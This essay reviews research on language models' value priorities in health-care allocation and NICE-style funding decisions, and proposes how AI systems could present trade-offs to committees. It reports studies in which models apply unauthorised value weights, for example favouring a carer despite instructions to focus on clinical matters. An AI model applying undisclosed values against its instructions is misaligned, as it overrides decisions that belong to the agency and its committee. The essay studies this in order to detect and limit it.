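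A model can give bad advice because it has the facts wrong, because its answers vary for no good reason, or because it consistently applies a value that nobody authorised. Treatment B, the hypothetical treatment for a severe condition, can illustrate all of these:

| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | The system recommends B because it has the wrong price | Correct the data and check it against the source |
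| Inconsistency | The system recommends B in one session and rejects it in the next, on the same facts | Fix how staff put the question, repeat it and report any disagreement |
| Unauthorised value judgement | The system always recommends B because it weights the gains by 1.7 when the agency's rule gives 1.2 | Have the agency set the weight |

Better data won't correct a weight, and a model that gives the same answer every time may still be applying the wrong one.

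### Working back from choices to values

A model may state one principle and recommend something that conflicts with it, so most researchers infer its priorities from its choices in dilemmas rather than asking for them. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 clinical cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. They labelled each recommendation by whether it promotes (+1), violates (−1) or leaves alone (0) each of four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing the patient's good fairly against other people's). Twelve models answered each case ten times and 25 physicians in the United States answered each case once, all without seeing the labels.

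The method then looks for the weights that best explain the choices:

log-odds of choosing the first recommendation = sum of (weight on each value × difference between the two labels)

Suppose a frail patient wants to go home. Discharge promotes autonomy and violates nonmaleficence, while a longer stay does the opposite. If promoting a value scores +1 and violating it scores −1, discharge scores 2 points higher than a longer stay on autonomy and 2 points lower on nonmaleficence. If a model's weights are 0.8 for autonomy and 0.3 for nonmaleficence, the log-odds of recommending discharge are 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, so the model is expected to recommend it about 73% of the time.

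Chandak and colleagues convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%. This widens the relative differences, so weights of 0.8 and 0.3 become shares in a ratio of nearly 7 to 1. A share of 44% for autonomy is therefore useful for comparing decision-makers, but not as an exchange rate like NICE's 1.7.

Autonomy had a share of 43.7% among the physicians as a group, but only 6.1% to 12.8% in four models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro). These four were further from the group than 95% of individual physicians were. The other eight models were within the physicians' range, with Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large the closest to the group. When other physicians relabelled the cases, the order of the models by distance from the group stayed largely the same, but the top value changed for six of the twelve. The evidence that GPT-5.2 differs from these physicians is therefore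 stronger than the evidence about any given model's top value.

The physicians disagreed with each other far more than each model disagreed with itself. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians supported the same recommendation, yet 11 of the 12 models typically gave the same answer all ten times. The models' written explanations mentioned an average of 86% of the relevant values, counting both sides of the dilemma equally. Someone reading a single explanation could easily think that the model had found the case finely balanced, when it would have made the same recommendation almost every time.

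Forcing a choice makes answers easy to compare, but it rules out some of the best ones. NICE's decision on exa-cel, for example, was temporary funding rather than a yes or no. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose, models still recommended one of the two options in about 99% of responses, so the instruction alone probably didn't produce the firm answers. But the cases still listed only two options and made delay difficult, so the experiment can't show what a model would suggest if it could ask questions or propose a compromise.

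### Justice as equal shares

Funding decisions depend mainly on justice, which covers several rival ideas of fairness. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, separated four of them: priority for the greatest need, help for people who face barriers to care, equal distribution of resources, and the greatest overall benefit. They gave 208 short cases about rare diseases to eleven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-20B, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3. Each case put two values in conflict, and the model had to reply with only A or B.

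Zhao and colleagues divided the number of times a model chose a value by the number of cases in which that value was at stake. Justice had the highest rate in every model, ranging from 57% in Qwen3-14B to 70% in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. Equal distribution accounted for the largest share of these choices, and need accounted for a smaller share. They conclude that models give too little weight to how ill patients are.

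This may be right, but the experiment is a weak test of it because the published comparisons set justice against autonomy and beneficence, not need against equal distribution. The label "equality" also covers whether a therapy costing, say, $2 million a year is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. Health economists would call that something closer to opportunity cost. A model that rejects such a therapy may be giving weight to the care other patients would lose, as NICE would, rather than favoring equal shares.

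The choices also varied with who had to decide in the case. For the three GPT models that OpenAI offers commercially, the odds of choosing autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding, and 3.7 times as high when a medical team was, as when a committee was. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias. However, they compared different cases instead of changing only the decision-maker in the same case, and some dilemmas naturally belong to committees. Of these models' 357 responses to cases involving justice, 324 were for cases with a committee deciding. The study also had no human comparison group, so people might show the same pattern.

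### Which patient gets the kidney?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) reused questions from earlier surveys so that models could be compared with people. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and three versions of Gemini (1.5 Pro, 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro). The models nearly always agreed with people when one patient was better placed in every respect, but differed from people in how they traded one consideration against another.

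In one experiment, patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The 289 human respondents tended to prioritize age over drinking, but might still choose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer. Many models put drinking first. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker, and both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of the patients' other characteristics.

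A rule of this kind gives one consideration unlimited weight, at least within the range tested. Applied to severity, such a rule would mean funding a tiny benefit for the sickest patients however much health others lost. NICE's modifier avoids this by capping the weight for severity at 1.7.

In harder cases with more information about each patient, models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to the hours the patient could work afterwards. People cared more about how long the patient had waited. The models' priorities here look more focused on efficiency, though the health gain that a QALY measures doesn't include hours of work.

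Models also rarely declared a tie. Across 14 pairs of patients, 17.3% of people's answers were minority choices, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% of the models' answers. When the researchers added an option to flip a coin, people used it regularly and models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but still much less than people did. Other wordings of the option, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", didn't change the overall result.

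Some of the difference in spread is expected, because repeated answers from one model should vary less than answers from many people, and even people who sometimes change their answers to such questions usually give the same one. The lack of ties is more worrying for a committee, because a firm answer hides close calls, where a small change in a weight would reverse the decision.

Training on human choices helped only partly. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, then tested them on further decisions by the same people. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58.0% accuracy to 76.7%, about the same as a simple decision tree (77.6%). After training with the coin option, the models did choose it, but more than 60% of their coin choices were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the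 person had chosen the coin.

### Newer models that prefer a lottery

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, found almost the opposite. It tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. In each case, two patients needed the same kidney, and one had a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet.

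Models and people agreed almost exactly that this patient was responsible for the behaviour, with average ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 out of 5. They disagreed about what should follow:

| | Gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit |
|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without extended reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 9.4% |

Most models instead chose at random which patient would receive the kidney. Consistent with this, they rated deciding by past behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 versus 3.9 out of 7). Their written reasoning typically acknowledged the patient's responsibility but gave priority to equal treatment. Llama 4 Scout, however, almost always chose the patient without the habit. GPT-5.4-mini came closest to the human pattern, but gave the kidney to the patient with the habit about 20% of the time, compared with 3.2% for people.

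The model's preference for a lottery is a clear example of a consistent value judgement. Many ethicists would defend it, and a health service might prefer it to the majority view in the survey. But neither the model nor the survey respondents have the authority to make that choice for a health service, so a developer who trained a model to stop favouring lotteries, in order to make it more "human", would be replacing one unauthorised value with another.

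The newer models draw lots between patients, whereas the older ones wouldn't flip a coin. Hosseini and colleagues repeated their question with wordings such as "flip a coin" and "leave it to chance", and the newer models still chose at random, so the wording doesn't explain the difference. They attribute it to the scenario. Their two patients differed only in past behaviour, which had the same medical effects for both, so models that disregarded it had no other basis for choosing. In the earlier kidney study, patients also differed in age, health or dependants. This explanation is plausible, but the models changed along with the scenario, so the newer ones may also be more willing to declare a tie. Testing both generations on both sets of cases would settle the question.

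Newer models don't reliably judge fairness more like people do. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a survey in which 150 people had judged whether they received a fair share of some treasure. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model tested, gave the same answer as the matching person 60.9% of the time. Phi-4-14B, a much smaller and older model, did so 67.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 55.1%. Models tended to demand stricter fairness than people did, favouring divisions in which nobody would rather have someone else's share. They also almost never accepted a swap that would help another person but leave themselves worse off, though some people did. The models were judging their own share, so the result is weak evidence of how they would divide care between strangers, but it is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will have more familiar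 values.

### The same facts in one conversation or two

Inconsistency can come from how an organisation sets up a system as well as from the model. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 to divide priority between two patients. Each patient would gain about 20 QALYs if treatment succeeded. The first had an 85% chance of success and the second 82.5%, so their expected gains were 17 and 16.5 QALYs. The instructions were to concentrate on clinical considerations.

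The researchers then repeated the question with one extra sentence about the patients' social circumstances, for instance that the second patient was a primary caregiver and the first was not. In one version, the model had its earlier answer in context, and in the other it received the same facts in a new call. Across four models and eight social characteristics, the effect of the extra sentence differed significantly between the two versions in 16 of 32 comparisons, compared with the one or two expected by chance.

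In 11 of the 16, the model moved further towards the second patient when it could see its earlier answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash mostly did the opposite. Gibson and colleagues suggest that asking again with a new fact implies that the fact should matter. Consistent with this explanation, repeating the question unchanged or adding an irrelevant case number had no significant effect.

Caregiving and low income affected the models' choices most, and sex had no effect. Describing the second patient as coming from a "disadvantaged background" rather than as having a lower income made GPT-5-mini switch to that patient in nearly every run. The effects shrank when the gap in expected benefit grew from 0.5 to 1.25 QALYs, and there was no meaningful shift at 5 QALYs. Social facts therefore seem to act as tie-breakers. That would limit the harm in clear cases, but many of the treatments that committees debate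 are close to the threshold.

Two of the faults occur together here. The model makes an unauthorised value judgement when it favours a carer despite instructions to focus on clinical matters, and it is inconsistent because it does so only when an earlier answer is visible. Always using a fresh call would make the procedure uniform, but the model might still give carers priority that the agency never approved.

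### Rankings that go round in circles

Housing services for homeless people face a conflict much like the one between severity and efficiency. Many American cities prioritise the most vulnerable households, but a service could instead favour those that would benefit most. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rank households in St. Louis using real records from 2021 to 2024. They ran open models on their own computers to keep the records confidential.

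The models' rankings varied between runs and between models, and they differed from the official vulnerability scores. They also predicted caseworkers' decisions less accurately than those scores, which weren't very good predictors either. Yet when models chose between pairs of households in a simpler exercise, their choices broadly resembled those of members of the public. A few sensible-looking answers are therefore poor evidence that a model can rank hundreds of people.

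A model's choice can differ from the official score without being wrong. Critics say the questionnaire behind the score is biased and oversimplifies people's needs, and caseworkers have sometimes favoured less vulnerable households that would gain more. But if a city's policy is to help the most vulnerable first, a model with an undisclosed preference for the best outcomes changes that policy.

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) looked at whether the rankings held together. Their models compared households two at a time. If a model puts household 1 above household 2, 2 above 3, and 3 above 1, no ranking can satisfy all three judgements. The researchers measured how often this happened:

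Consistency = 1 − (circular triples ÷ largest possible number of circular triples)

For a long list, the consistency score is roughly 1 minus four times the share of triples that are circular. If 5% are circular, the score is about 0.8. Choosing at random would make a quarter of them circular, which gives a score close to 0.

A model can avoid circles and still produce a different ranking each time, so the researchers also compared rankings from separate runs. They tested three small models, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1, on four datasets, three of homeless households and one of emergency department patients. Llama had the fewest circles in all four datasets. Qwen had the most stable rankings in all four, but also the most circles in three. Collecting more comparisons made the rankings more stable but did not reduce the share of circular triples, so a stable ranking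 can be based on contradictory judgements.

A ranking could pass both tests and still be unfair. A system that put households in alphabetical order, for example, would never produce a circle and would give the same list every time. The researchers acknowledge that their measures can't detect a judge that is biased in a perfectly consistent way. The three models are also far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, which may do better on both measures.

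### Where should 1,000 lead tests go?

In most of these experiments the researchers supplied the facts, but *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?* (Afane, Wang and Chen, 2025) had models find them. It asked them to plan how to distribute 1,000 blood lead tests for children across Chicago's neighbourhoods, then did the same for New York and Washington, D.C. The prompt listed the criteria: the number of untested children, past lead exposure, the rate of high test results, and the share of residents with public health insurance, which in the United States is often a sign of low income.

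The researchers named three top-priority areas in each city and counted how many appeared in each model's top three:

| Model and mode | Chicago | New York | Washington | Total out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5, Deep Research | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 5, Agent Mode | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude 4.5, Extended Thinking | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Claude 4.5, Deep Research | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Deep Research | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

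The models' average accuracy was 46%, and none of them put West Englewood, one of the worst-affected parts of Chicago, in its top three. Longer research didn't guarantee a better answer. ChatGPT's Agent Mode took 23 minutes on average and Claude's Extended Thinking took under three, but they got the same score.

Some of this was factual error. Models cited old figures when the same source had newer ones, and relied on articles that called a neighbourhood vulnerable without giving any data. In Washington, postal district 20011 had many untested children and nearly twice the rate of high lead results of any other district. Claude's Deep Research and Gemini both left it out of their top three, which would be hard to defend under any reasonable weighting of those two criteria.

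Other differences may not be errors. The study's list of correct answers relies partly on its Priority Score, which gives the rate of high results a weight of 0.5 and sets the other weights from the correlation between public insurance and that rate. A correlation can help predict where lead exposure is high, but it doesn't measure how much insurance should matter to a health department. Using it to set weights also risks counting the same risk twice, as some weighted scoring models do. The formula is also unclear, because with a correlation of 0.6, the written explanation gives public insurance a weight of 0.3, while the published algorithm gives it 0.6. The models received the criteria without weights, so they had to choose their own, and the accuracy figure counts a different choice as a mistake.

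Three of the five configurations ranked Hunts Point–Mott Haven, an area of New York with very low lead rates, in their top three and gave it between 90 and 120 tests. They may have overestimated its lead rates, or they may have given more weight to poverty than to measured exposure. Giving the models a table of correct figures would help distinguish these explanations. If the area then ranked lower, incorrect data probably caused the original ranking. If it stayed near the top every time, the health department would have to decide whether poverty should count for that much.

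## How should an AI system lay out a trade-off for decision-makers?

An AI system could present the same calculation about a treatment as a score, a place in a ranking or a page of figures, and each format leaves the committee a different amount to decide. For most funding decisions, it should present a table of consequences with break-even weights, which show how much extra weight a value would need to change the decision. This recommendation rests mainly on the experience of HTA bodies, because the most relevant experiments tested doctors and members of the public, not funding committees.

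### Five ways to show the same results

Of the three hypothetical treatments, A has no special claim, B is for a severe condition and C is for a condition concentrated in deprived areas. Each would treat 1,000 patients, and the threshold is £30,000 per QALY. Suppose A and B benefit all deprivation groups equally, and every group bears an equal share of the losses. Suppose also that an AI system multiplies QALYs gained by severely ill patients by 1.7, and QALYs gained or lost in the most deprived fifth of the population by 1.5.

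| Form of output | What the committee would see |
|---|---|
| One weighted score | A 110, B 161, C 11 |
| Ranked list | B, A, C |
| Table of consequences | For B: £16 million spent, 400 QALYs gained by severely ill patients, 533 lost by others (and the same for A and C) |
| Results under several weight sets | A always passes, B passes only with a high weight for severity, C only with extra weight for deprivation |
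| Break-even weights | A 0.8, B 1.33, C 1.36 |

The score is quick to read and applies the same weights to every case. But readers can't tell from a score of 161 that B's patients gain 133 fewer QALYs than other patients lose. HTA experience is mostly evidence against using scores. In multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a change of scale can reverse which option has the higher total, and most of the experts NICE consulted advised against weighting NICE's additional criteria. The severity modifier also produces a weighted result, but it covers only one value and its weights are public.

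A ranked list does not even show how large the differences are. With equal weights, a list of only B and C would put C first, although both reduce total health. A ranking was useful to Colombia's health ministry, which had 105 technologies to consider and a fixed sum to spend. NICE usually appraises one treatment at a time and needs to know whether that treatment is worth its cost, which a ranking cannot show.

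A table of consequences keeps the conflict visible and is useful when people haven't agreed how to weight the values. It is also closest to what NICE already asks for, including QALYs gained and lost by each deprivation group. But a committee can use the table to reach a decision without working out what weight that decision implies. In the exa-cel appraisals, for instance, the committee never published how much of its higher limit was for inequality.

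Showing results under several weight sets makes the effect of each value clearer:

| Weight for severity | Weight for deprivation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +100 | −133 | −27 |
| 1.2 | 1 | +100 | −53 | −27 |
| 1.7 | 1 | +100 | +147 | −27 |
| 1 | 1.5 | +110 | −147 | +11 |
| 1.7 | 1.5 | +110 | +161 | +11 |

A passes in every row, so members can agree to fund it without agreeing about values. NICE uses a simple version of this method when it asks for net health benefit with and without the severity modifier. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the rows, and adding rows can change the proportion in which an option passes. B passes in two of the five, which a hurried reader might take as two votes out of five.

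Break-even weights avoid the problem of choosing which weights to try, because the analyst calculates the weight at which the decision changes. Robson and colleagues did a similar calculation when they compared screening reminders. But a break-even weight alone doesn't show how many people a decision affects or who they are, so the table of consequences should appear beside it.

### Calculating the break-even weights

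B's break-even weight applies only to the QALYs its patients gain, so it is 533 ÷ 400, or 1.33. C takes another step, because people in the most deprived fifth both gain and lose health. They gain 160 of C's 400 QALYs. If every group bears an equal share of the 427 QALYs that C displaces, they also lose 85.3. Everyone else gains 240 and loses 341.3. C breaks even when the weighted net gain in the most deprived fifth equals the net loss among everyone else:

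(160 − 85.3) × weight = 341.3 − 240

Break-even weight = 101.3 ÷ 74.7 = 1.36

Under NICE's moderate gradient, the most deprived fifth bears 24% of the loss (102.4 QALYs) instead of 20%. Its net gain falls to 57.6 QALYs, the net loss among everyone else falls to 84.3, and the break-even weight rises to 1.46 (84.3 ÷ 57.6).

The figures for B and C aren't comparable, even though they are almost the same. B's weight doesn't account for the fact that some people who lose care may also be severely ill. If the displaced QALYs had an average severity weight of 1.125, B would need a weight of 1.5. If C's weight applied only to gains, as B's does, C would need 1.17. Extending C's weight from the most deprived fifth to the two most deprived fifths would also lower its figure, from 1.36 to 1.30. An AI system should therefore state exactly whose gains and losses a weight covers.

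A treatment can also deserve priority for more than one reason. If C's condition were severe enough for a weight of 1.2, its patients' gains would count as 480 QALYs, and C would pass with no extra weight for deprivation. When two values are involved, the system should show which combinations of weights would be enough for the treatment to pass, because showing only a separate break-even weight for each value could make the treatment look harder to justify than it is.

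### A complete display for B and C

A one-page display for the committee might look like this:

| | Treatment B | Treatment C |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost for 1,000 patients | £16 million | £12.8 million |
| Who gains | Severely ill patients, 400 QALYs | Patients with the condition, 400 QALYs, 160 of them in the most deprived fifth |
| Who loses, at £30,000 per QALY | Other NHS patients, 533 QALYs; nobody knows which patients | Other NHS patients, 427 QALYs; an assumed 85 to 102 in the most deprived fifth |
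| Net health benefit, equal weights | −133 QALYs | −27 QALYs |
| Passes at £30,000 if | QALYs gained by the severely ill count at least 1.33 times | Gains and losses in the most deprived fifth count at least 1.36 times (1.46 with the moderate gradient) |
| Weight needed at £35,000 | 1.14 | No extra weight |
| Weight needed at £25,000 | 1.6 | 2.94 (4.02 with the moderate gradient) |
| Weight needed at £13,000 | 3.08 | No weight is high enough |
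| Authorised weight | 1.2 or 1.7, depending on which side of the 0.95 cut-off the shortfall falls | None; the committee must judge |
| Extra cost per patient at which it passes with equal weights | £12,000 | £12,000 |

A single break-even weight would miss how much the comparison between B and C depends on the threshold. At £30,000, C looks like the easier case because its net loss is much smaller. But at £25,000 it needs a far higher weight than B, because the extra displaced care also takes health from the most deprived fifth, so each unit of weight achieves less. Below £16,000 per QALY, or £19,200 with the moderate gradient, people in that fifth lose more health than they gain, so giving their health more weight would make C look worse.

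The last row shows the committee another option, which is to negotiate a lower price. With equal weights, B passes if its extra cost falls from £16,000 to £12,000 per patient. With a severity weight of 1.2, it passes at £14,400. Companies and the NHS often settle disputes like this through price, so a display that offered only "fund" or "reject" would omit a common solution.

NICE might object to the inequality figures because it bans inequality weights, and it does not list break-even weights among its required outputs. Calculating break-even weights from unweighted results doesn't apply a weight to anyone, so it seems compatible with the reasons for the ban. But NICE has not approved the calculation, so companies should not assume they could submit it.

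### The judgement that remains

A break-even weight narrows the question members have to answer. For B, they only have to decide whether severely ill patients' QALYs deserve at least 1.33 times as much weight as other people's, not exactly how much severity matters. A member who would set the weight at 1.5 and one who would set it at 3 can both vote for B without resolving their disagreement.

Decision-makers still have to answer the narrower question, which the arithmetic cannot settle. A break-even weight of 1.33 can make the answer look obvious because it sounds like a small adjustment. The same trade-off means that other patients lose four QALYs for every three that B's patients gain, which sounds much less modest. An AI system should give both versions and should not call a break-even weight "low" or "reasonable", since that would be a recommendation.

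Survey evidence can inform this judgement, but the system should show how opinion divides as well as the average. For a break-even weight, the most useful figure is the share of people who would accept a weight at least that high. The published results for inequality don't report quite this figure. In the survey of England, about 82% of respondents gave the poorest some extra priority, compared with 66% in the American survey, but some of them might have chosen a weight below 1.36. Even so, these percentages would be more useful to a committee deciding on C than a median weight of seven.

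Every weight also needs its source and date. NICE's weight of 1.7, for example, could accurately be labelled "in use since 2022; set to preserve the total extra weight of an earlier rule, not to match public preferences". Thresholds need dates too. NICE's May 2025 instructions on inequality analysis use the old limits of £20,000 and £30,000 as examples. A system that copied those limits would report that C needs a weight of 8.5 at the bottom of the range, when the current figure is 2.94.

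### Uncertain facts and disputed values

Committees are often unsure how well a treatment works and divided about how much severity should count. More research can reduce the first problem but not the second, so the display should keep them apart. Suppose B's gain could plausibly be anywhere from 350 to 450 QALYs. The table shows its net health benefit at £30,000 per QALY:

| QALYs gained by B's patients | Severity weight 1 | Severity weight 1.2 | Severity weight 1.7 | Break-even weight |
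|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | −183 | −113 | +62 | 1.52 |
| 400 | −133 | −53 | +147 | 1.33 |
| 450 | −83 | +7 | +232 | 1.19 |

A longer trial could help to establish which row is right, but not which column to use. With a weight of 1, B fails even if the trial underestimated the gain, and with a weight of 1.7 it passes even if the trial overestimated it. Better evidence about the gain could change the decision only if the weight is 1.2. A system that gave all nine results equal probability could report a 44% chance that B is good value, but members could not tell from that figure whether to ask for more data or discuss their values.

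NICE's cut-off adds a third kind of uncertainty, because it determines which column applies to B. When the plausible range of shortfalls crosses a cut-off, the system should show the results on both sides and state how close the main estimate is to the cut-off.

### How recommendations change people's judgement

Adding a recommendation to the display would save the committee work, but it could also change how members read everything else. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% even among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced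 ones. The AI product was simulated, however, and a real one might make errors less often or in more obvious places.

A recommendation can also affect people without making them less accurate overall. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people in the UK judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some received a recommendation from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Others could explore the evidence with the system's help but got no recommendation, and a control group had no AI.

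Accuracy was about the same in every group. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before deciding that a theme was present, which changed the balance of their mistakes. Adding an explanation did not prevent this, and the estimated effect was largest in the group that saw one. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as the control group, but took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task were just as susceptible, although they were members of the public, not professionals.

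*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence in favour of recommendations. In the experiment, 228 critical care physicians chose treatments for difficult hypothetical cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician saw one kind of AI advice. A panel of specialists had rated every possible choice beforehand.

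| What physicians saw | Optimal decisions | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The recommendations were poor, yet physicians who saw them did better than those who saw only options to avoid. No format produced significantly different results from having no advice. Physicians often improved on a weak recommendation by choosing a similar treatment, and a few wrote that a weak recommendation made them think harder about the patient. Some who saw several options found them confusing, and one complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

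This result suggests that providing more information and no recommendation is not necessarily better. But the same study found signs of overreliance. Physicians chose the exact treatment the system recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when they had no advice, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was bad.

Effects like these may be weaker in everyday work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics that compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and there was no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. Notes may not record every influence on a decision, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will copy whatever an AI system suggests.

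Almost all of these tasks had a right answer, or at least one specialists could agree on. A funding decision about B has neither, so bad advice is harder to detect. A radiologist may later learn that a patient had cancer after all, but a committee cannot learn from later events that it gave severity too much weight.

### When should the system recommend?

An AI system has the strongest case for making a recommendation when the agency has already settled the value judgements. If B's shortfall is clearly below the 0.95 cut-off, NICE's rule gives B a weight of 1.2 and a net health benefit of −53 at £30,000, so the system can report that B does not pass under that rule. This saves members time and treats similar cases alike. The system should name the rule in the same sentence as the result, so that members know whose judgement they are reading and can still consider what the rule leaves out.

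NICE has not set a weight for inequality, so the system has no authorised basis for recommending C. A recommendation would save the committee the hardest part of its work, but the agency gave that part to people. The system should say only that C passes if the committee gives health in the most deprived fifth at least 1.36 times the weight. Members under time pressure may find this unsatisfying, as some of the physicians did, so the display should put the one or two questions that decide the case at the top and supporting detail on later pages.

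The order in which members see information may also help. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* takes its title from the main result of a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. Committee members could similarly write down whether they would accept B, and why, before they see any recommendation or hear each other's views. The chair would then know how far they disagreed at the start.

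People may also want a system to challenge them. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), participants chose which AI adviser they would consult about a dilemma. In 40% of cases they chose one that shared their reasons but recommended a different decision, and in 31% they chose one that agreed with them on both. This suggests that a member who favours B because severe illness matters might welcome the best argument against it on the same grounds, for instance that B may take care away from other severely ill people. The result does not show that consulting such an adviser would improve people's decisions.

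The evidence for these proposals varies a lot:

| Proposal | Basis |
|---|---|
| Have people judge before they see the advice | Tested on trainee teachers |
| Offer evidence without a recommendation | Tested on word puzzles, where it kept people's standards of evidence steady; listing options brought physicians no clear benefit |
| Argue against the reader's choice from the reader's own values | Tested only as a preference between advisers |
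| Show results by deprivation group, and with and without a severity weight | Required by NICE; inferred for AI systems |
| Show break-even weights, both sides of a cut-off, and facts apart from values | Inferred from HTA |

### Checks before use

Before a committee relies on an AI system, the agency should find out whether its output depends on things that ought not to matter. Language models can change their answers when an earlier answer is visible or when a prompt describes the same disadvantage in different words. Four checks would catch many of these problems:

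| Check | What to do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs | Give the system the same case in many fresh sessions, and compare every figure and verdict | Tested in research on models |
| Swapped order | Put C before B, and losses before gains | Common in surveys of people; inferred for this use |
| Reworded facts | Replace "£16 million" with "£16,000 for each of 1,000 patients", or "deprived" with "low-income" | Tested in research on models |
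| Comparison with authorised weights | Vary the cost until the verdict changes, and work out the weight this implies | Inferred from preference surveys |

An agency needs more than a handful of repeat runs to detect occasional changes in a system's verdict. If a system gives a different verdict 5% of the time, 20 runs have about a 36% chance of missing it, and 60 runs have about a 5% chance. When verdicts differ, the agency should report the disagreement instead of keeping the most common answer, because the case may be close.

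The comparison with authorised weights can detect a system that is perfectly consistent but applies the wrong values. It works much like a survey that looks for the point where a person switches from one option to another:

Implied weight = extra cost at which the verdict changes ÷ (QALYs gained × threshold)

B gains 0.4 QALYs per patient, worth £12,000 at £30,000 per QALY. With an authorised weight of 1.2, the system should stop recommending B once the extra cost rises above £14,400. If it keeps recommending B up to £18,000, it is applying a weight of 1.5. For C, the same test would show how much priority the system gives to deprivation. The agency has no authorised weight for deprivation, so it could not judge whether the answer was right, but it could decide whether to let the system make recommendations about inequality at all.

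The agency also needs to check the underlying model. NICE's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in health economic modelling* (2025) describes tests in which an AI tool rebuilt one of NICE's economic models in 24 minutes and reached the same conclusions about cost-effectiveness. But total costs and QALYs differed from the original by 23% with one language model and 37% with another. The company that ran the test found only three errors in 1,500 lines of code, and attributed most of the difference to assumptions the AI tool had made. If B's estimated gain were wrong by 23%, its break-even weight could be anywhere from 1.08 to 1.73, enough to change the decision under either of NICE's weights. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but one that codes better can still use different assumptions.

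Human checks can fail as well. In another test in the same report, an AI tool checked a NICE model against a list of 14 criteria, and its result differed from the human reviewer's on one of them because a person had made a mistake in setting up the test. This supports having both people and software check the calculations.

None of these checks would show how a committee responds to the display. NICE's report suggests a mock appraisal, in which AI prepares or critiques the evidence alongside a standard process. The mock appraisal could also give one group of members a recommendation and another break-even weights, then compare their decisions and reasons.

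### What HTA bodies require

The rules on AI that HTA bodies have published so far deal mainly with evidence. NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* applies to companies and to the academic groups that assess evidence for NICE. Both should use AI only when it adds demonstrable value, and should first present a more explainable method if a suitable one exists. They must declare how they used AI, explain why they chose the method, and validate the results. AI should support people rather than replace them, and the organisation that submits the evidence remains accountable for all of it.

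NICE last reviewed the statement in August 2024 and plans to replace it with fuller guidance. Its *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation* sets a deadline of March 2027 for a best-practice framework. The report on economic modelling proposes 19 early principles, including human oversight at critical stages and training for committee members, but it carries a disclaimer that it does not represent NICE's future position.

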